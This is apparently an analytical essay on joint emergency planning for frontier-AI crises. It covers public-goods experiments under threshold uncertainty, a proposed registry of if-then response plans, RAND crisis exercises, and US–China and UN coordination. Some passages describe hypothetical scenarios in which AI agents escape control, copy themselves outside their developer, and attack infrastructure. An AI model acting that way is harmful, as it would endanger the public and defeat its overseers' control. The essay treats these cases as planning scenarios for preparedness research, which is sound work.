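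The plan has to be joint because no organisation controls everything needed to carry it out. A developer can switch off its own copies of a model but can't see into a hospital's network. The hospital can disconnect its computers but may not know whether the same problem is occurring elsewhere. A cloud company can cut off a customer but may not know that the customer's agents are attacking anyone. Governments can order all of them to act, as the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would allow, but officials would depend on the others for information about the emergency.

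Each organisation also has reasons to leave the work to someone else. Suppose a standby team costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $30 million of expected damage, of which only $3 million would fall on the developer. Society gains more than the team costs, but the company loses $7 million. Mengesha adds that companies prefer to keep their plans vague. A published trigger for shutting down a model limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. If the trigger is too sensitive, false alarms will also create pressure to relax it.

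Governments face a similar problem because voters rarely notice when a disaster has been prevented. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet the researchers estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

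### How uncertainty affects cooperation

Economists have tested when people will pay to avoid a shared disaster. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. They did not tell the players that they had climate change in mind, so the results apply to other dangers with a tipping point.

Each player had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic game, each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Players had a further €20 they couldn't spend, so nobody could end up owing money. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither was binding.

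Some groups faced an uncertain loss, some an uncertain threshold, and some both. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had bought their chips.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Average chips bought by the group | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | None |

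Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. This is because of what a chip is worth to its buyer. When the threshold is known to be 150, a fair share of 15 chips costs €6 and pays back €0.75. A player who expects the others to buy their share therefore spends a net €5.25 to avoid losing €15.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, even a group that has bought more than 100 chips can't tell which chip will make the difference. One more chip cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets a €0.05 payout, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, as AI developers are.

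Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point where cooperation fails. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of *r* chips, an additional expensive chip is worth 15/*r* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This exceeds its €1 price only when *r* is below about 15.8, so cooperation should hold with a range of 10 chips but not with a range of 20.

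| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Up to €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

The results changed about where the theory predicted. The six other groups in the 145-to-155 game also kept at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. However, the results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those of the 2012 paper, so the second paper probably reuses the data from those groups and isn't an independent repeat of that part of the experiment.

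Frontier AI looks more like the games in which cooperation failed, because nobody knows how capable a model has to be, or how weak its safeguards, before a disaster becomes likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that players cooperated least when they did not even know how likely each possible threshold was, which is the position AI developers are in.

Better tests might help by narrowing the range. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play a ten-round game with a threshold somewhere between $0 and $240. In some games, an unexpected warning after five rounds narrowed this range. A warning that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 encouraged cooperation, though not reliably, while a vaguer warning of $84 to $156 did not. If AI works the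 same way, a test that shows only that models are getting more dangerous will not persuade rival companies to hold back.

In the 2014 experiment, groups with an uncertain loss did at least as well as the others. Mengesha is therefore wrong to cite it as evidence that cooperation collapses when the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, and not only when its location is. But even the smallest loss in the game, €10, was well above the €5.25 cost of a fair share, so the experiment did not test what happens when people disagree about whether there is any catastrophe to avoid, as people who disagree about AI often do.

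Students playing for a few euros are also only a rough model of companies with billions at stake. The players were equals who each decided once, at the same time, whereas AI developers differ in size and can watch one another. The experiments are good evidence about how the incentives work but much weaker evidence about how likely real companies are to cooperate.

### A registry of emergency plans

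Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, in which organisations would file their emergency plans before they needed them. It would work like this:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control but can't improve itself.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an if-then plan for the scenarios that concern them. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
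3. A public authority compares the plans, which all follow one format and carry a date. It looks for gaps, such as a task that everyone expects someone else to do, and for plans that would get in each other's way.
4. Drills and real incidents show which plans failed, and the panel revises the library.

Many people could read the scenarios, but only the authority and the organisations involved would see the plans. A company with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act once its own trigger had occurred.

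For a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the victim might plan to send technical traces of the attack to every large developer within an hour of suspecting that an AI agent was responsible. Each developer would specify in its own plan who receives the message and how soon they will search the company's logs. If one developer promised an answer in four hours and another in two weeks, the authority could see the problem before an attack.

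Parts of emergency planning for AGI come from older systems. Nuclear regulators use a common international scale to rate accidents, so that an operator in one country and an official in another can describe an emergency in the same terms. Under the International Health Regulations, a government has to assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours and notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of finding that it may be an international emergency. In the United States, each sector of critical infrastructure has a lead federal agency that keeps in regular contact with the companies that run the infrastructure.

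These systems depend on categories that don't exist for AI incidents. A doctor can test for a virus, but a strange event on a network might be a human hacker, a misbehaving agent or a faulty update. The organisers of these systems also had decades to learn from small failures, yet Mengesha concedes that many countries lack the capacity to meet the health regulations. He takes this as a reason to start early.

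He also lists ways the registry could fail. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or companies might persuade it to leave out scenarios that are awkward for them. An organisation could file an impressive plan it has no staff to carry out, and officials could mistake a full set of plans for readiness.

The experiments also suggest that announcing intentions does not secure cooperation when the threshold is uncertain. In the 2012 game with an uncertain threshold, groups pledged about 158 chips on average and bought 77. Mengesha thinks that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially. That is plausible for tasks that take little effort, such as answering a call or searching logs, because a company gains almost nothing by breaking its word, but much less so for shutting down a profitable model. The bond would then have to be large enough to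 deter the company from breaking its word. Someone other than the company would also have to decide whether the trigger had occurred, which requires access to the company's data.

Mengesha thinks a useful first version of the registry needs only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review their plans, and regular exercises.

### What RAND's exercises found

RAND, an American research organisation, has run crisis exercises of this kind with officials and experts. Rich Girven of RAND reported that by October 2025 its "Infinite Potential" series had included 52 sessions on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 people usually play senior members of the National Security Council and advise the president on a crisis that changes partway through.

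Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four game sessions about a massive cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed, and the government could not follow both courses at once. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China could start a confrontation with the country whose cooperation it most needed.

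Players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defences for power and water systems and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. They also wanted to shut down selected machines, but they doubted that the government knew which ones were vulnerable or could reach the companies that ran them. They said the United States lacked both a plan for responding to such an attack and the means to carry out a response.

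The other scenarios produced different priorities. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten sessions they ran with 119 people on the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

In RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used interviews, published research and five exercises to examine what business and civil society could do. They recommend that developers and cloud companies set up clear routes for escalating problems. They also recommend that even small firms using AI put an executive in charge of it, list where they use it and make sure staff can override it. Insurers and large customers could require such precautions before doing business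 with a firm. Unions, professional bodies and community groups could give credible information to people who no longer trust the company or government involved.

An exercise can reveal a gap in a plan, but it can't show how likely the crisis is, because the designers chose the crisis. RAND's researchers built the robot scenario around a loss of control. Players who have spent two hours on such a crisis will naturally say the country needs to prepare for one. They also don't have to pay for what they recommend, and nobody can check whether isolating the data centres would have worked.

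Of the 50 people in the four robot sessions, 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom attended the same session, and the other 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors, including prominent funders of AI safety research, though it says donors have no influence on its findings. The exercises are good evidence that informed people could not find an existing plan, but they don't reliably show which plan would be best.

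### Whether restraint hands the lead to China

The players' dilemma over China also arises in peacetime. Opponents of strict American rules argue that China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does, and that the leading country will gain a lasting military and economic advantage, so American restraint would give that advantage to China. The claim that China will continue is plausible. According to Görgen, China's AI industry passed 1 trillion yuan in 2025 and was expected to grow by more than 30 per cent in 2026. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers prepared with RAND, predicts that the race will intensify as AGI gets closer.

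Some forms of restraint would reduce a country's lead in AI much more than others. As a hypothetical example, suppose the United States is eight months ahead. If every new model has to wait 30 days for a safety review while the developer continues its research, the lead in released models falls to about seven months and stays there. A rule that slowed research itself by 10 per cent would reduce the lead by about 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in under seven years. A one-year halt would eliminate it within eight months. Someone can therefore object to a long pause without objecting to audits or incident reports.

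Some safety measures would also help the United States compete. Better security for model weights makes it harder for a rival to steal models that cost billions to train. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly that resilience and risk management belong at the centre of a competitive strategy. A country that puts unreliable AI into its power grid or army to stay ahead may lose more from one serious failure than it gained by moving fast.

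China may also be willing to limit some uses of AI. Its government already requires companies to register many public AI services, although those rules deal more with political content than with loss of control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, so this is weak evidence that either would accept a limit on frontier training.

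The hardest part of any such limit would be checking that the other side kept to it. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players face a Chinese drive to build AGI within a year and an American company's claim to have built it already. Players could not judge how urgent the race was without knowing whether such claims were true, and Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across the six sessions. Satellite photographs can show large data centres, but not what a company is training inside them.

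Barrett and Dannenberg doubted that fear of a disaster would hold an agreement together when countries are unsure where the threshold for disaster lies, and recommended penalties for countries that stay out. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which restricted trade with non-members. Countries that joined an AI agreement might share advanced chips with one another and deny them to outsiders. But the United States already restricts chip exports to China, so it would have to offer to relax those controls in return for limits it could verify. Many in Congress would oppose that, and the offer would lose value as China made better chips of its own.

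The argument about China is therefore a strong objection to a long pause that only the United States has to observe. It is a weak objection to measures that cause little delay, and it barely applies to a shared emergency plan, because an AI agent that spreads across networks could harm both countries.

### The US–China channel and the wider forums

The United States and China have taken a first step towards such a plan. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be only stylistic, but a dialogue on superintelligence would have to deal with loss of control, which a dialogue on AI could leave out in favour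 of trade and business.

The incident channel could help with the problem that RAND's players faced. If American officials suspected a Chinese attack, they could ask China about it, share some evidence and find out whether Chinese networks had the same trouble. China might lie, and each side would hesitate to reveal weaknesses in its own systems, but a call would still give officials one more piece of evidence before they chose between confrontation and cooperation.

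A hotline between the United States and China is of little use if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. To make refusal less likely, the two governments could agree in advance which incidents require a call, how soon to make it and which technical staff should join. They could also practise with a harmless scenario every few months.

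The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes many more countries. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 along with the scientific panel, and scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments discuss AI there with companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue can't bind anyone, excludes military uses, and meets only once a year, which is too rarely to help in a crisis. It is most useful to countries that have no frontier developers but would suffer from an accident, since they have no place in talks between the United States and China.

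Meanwhile, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Görgen, a Brazilian government specialist, describes it as a multilateral body with a focus on the global South. He contrasts it with the American approach of executive orders and company proposals, including Sam Altman's idea of an international forum, led by Washington, that would make access to AI depend on meeting its standards. He has a point that countries outside the two leading powers want a say and that China offered them one. But getting China to accept limits would be much harder than founding the organisation, and after five months it is too early to know whether the organisation will try.

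Countries risk splitting into two groups with different rules and different words for the same emergency. Mengesha argues for compatible procedures rather than identical rules, starting with whoever is willing. The United States and China could use their dialogue to agree on a short scale for rating AI incidents, much as nuclear regulators did, and then offer it to both the UN and the Shanghai organisation. Neither country would have to slow its research to do this.
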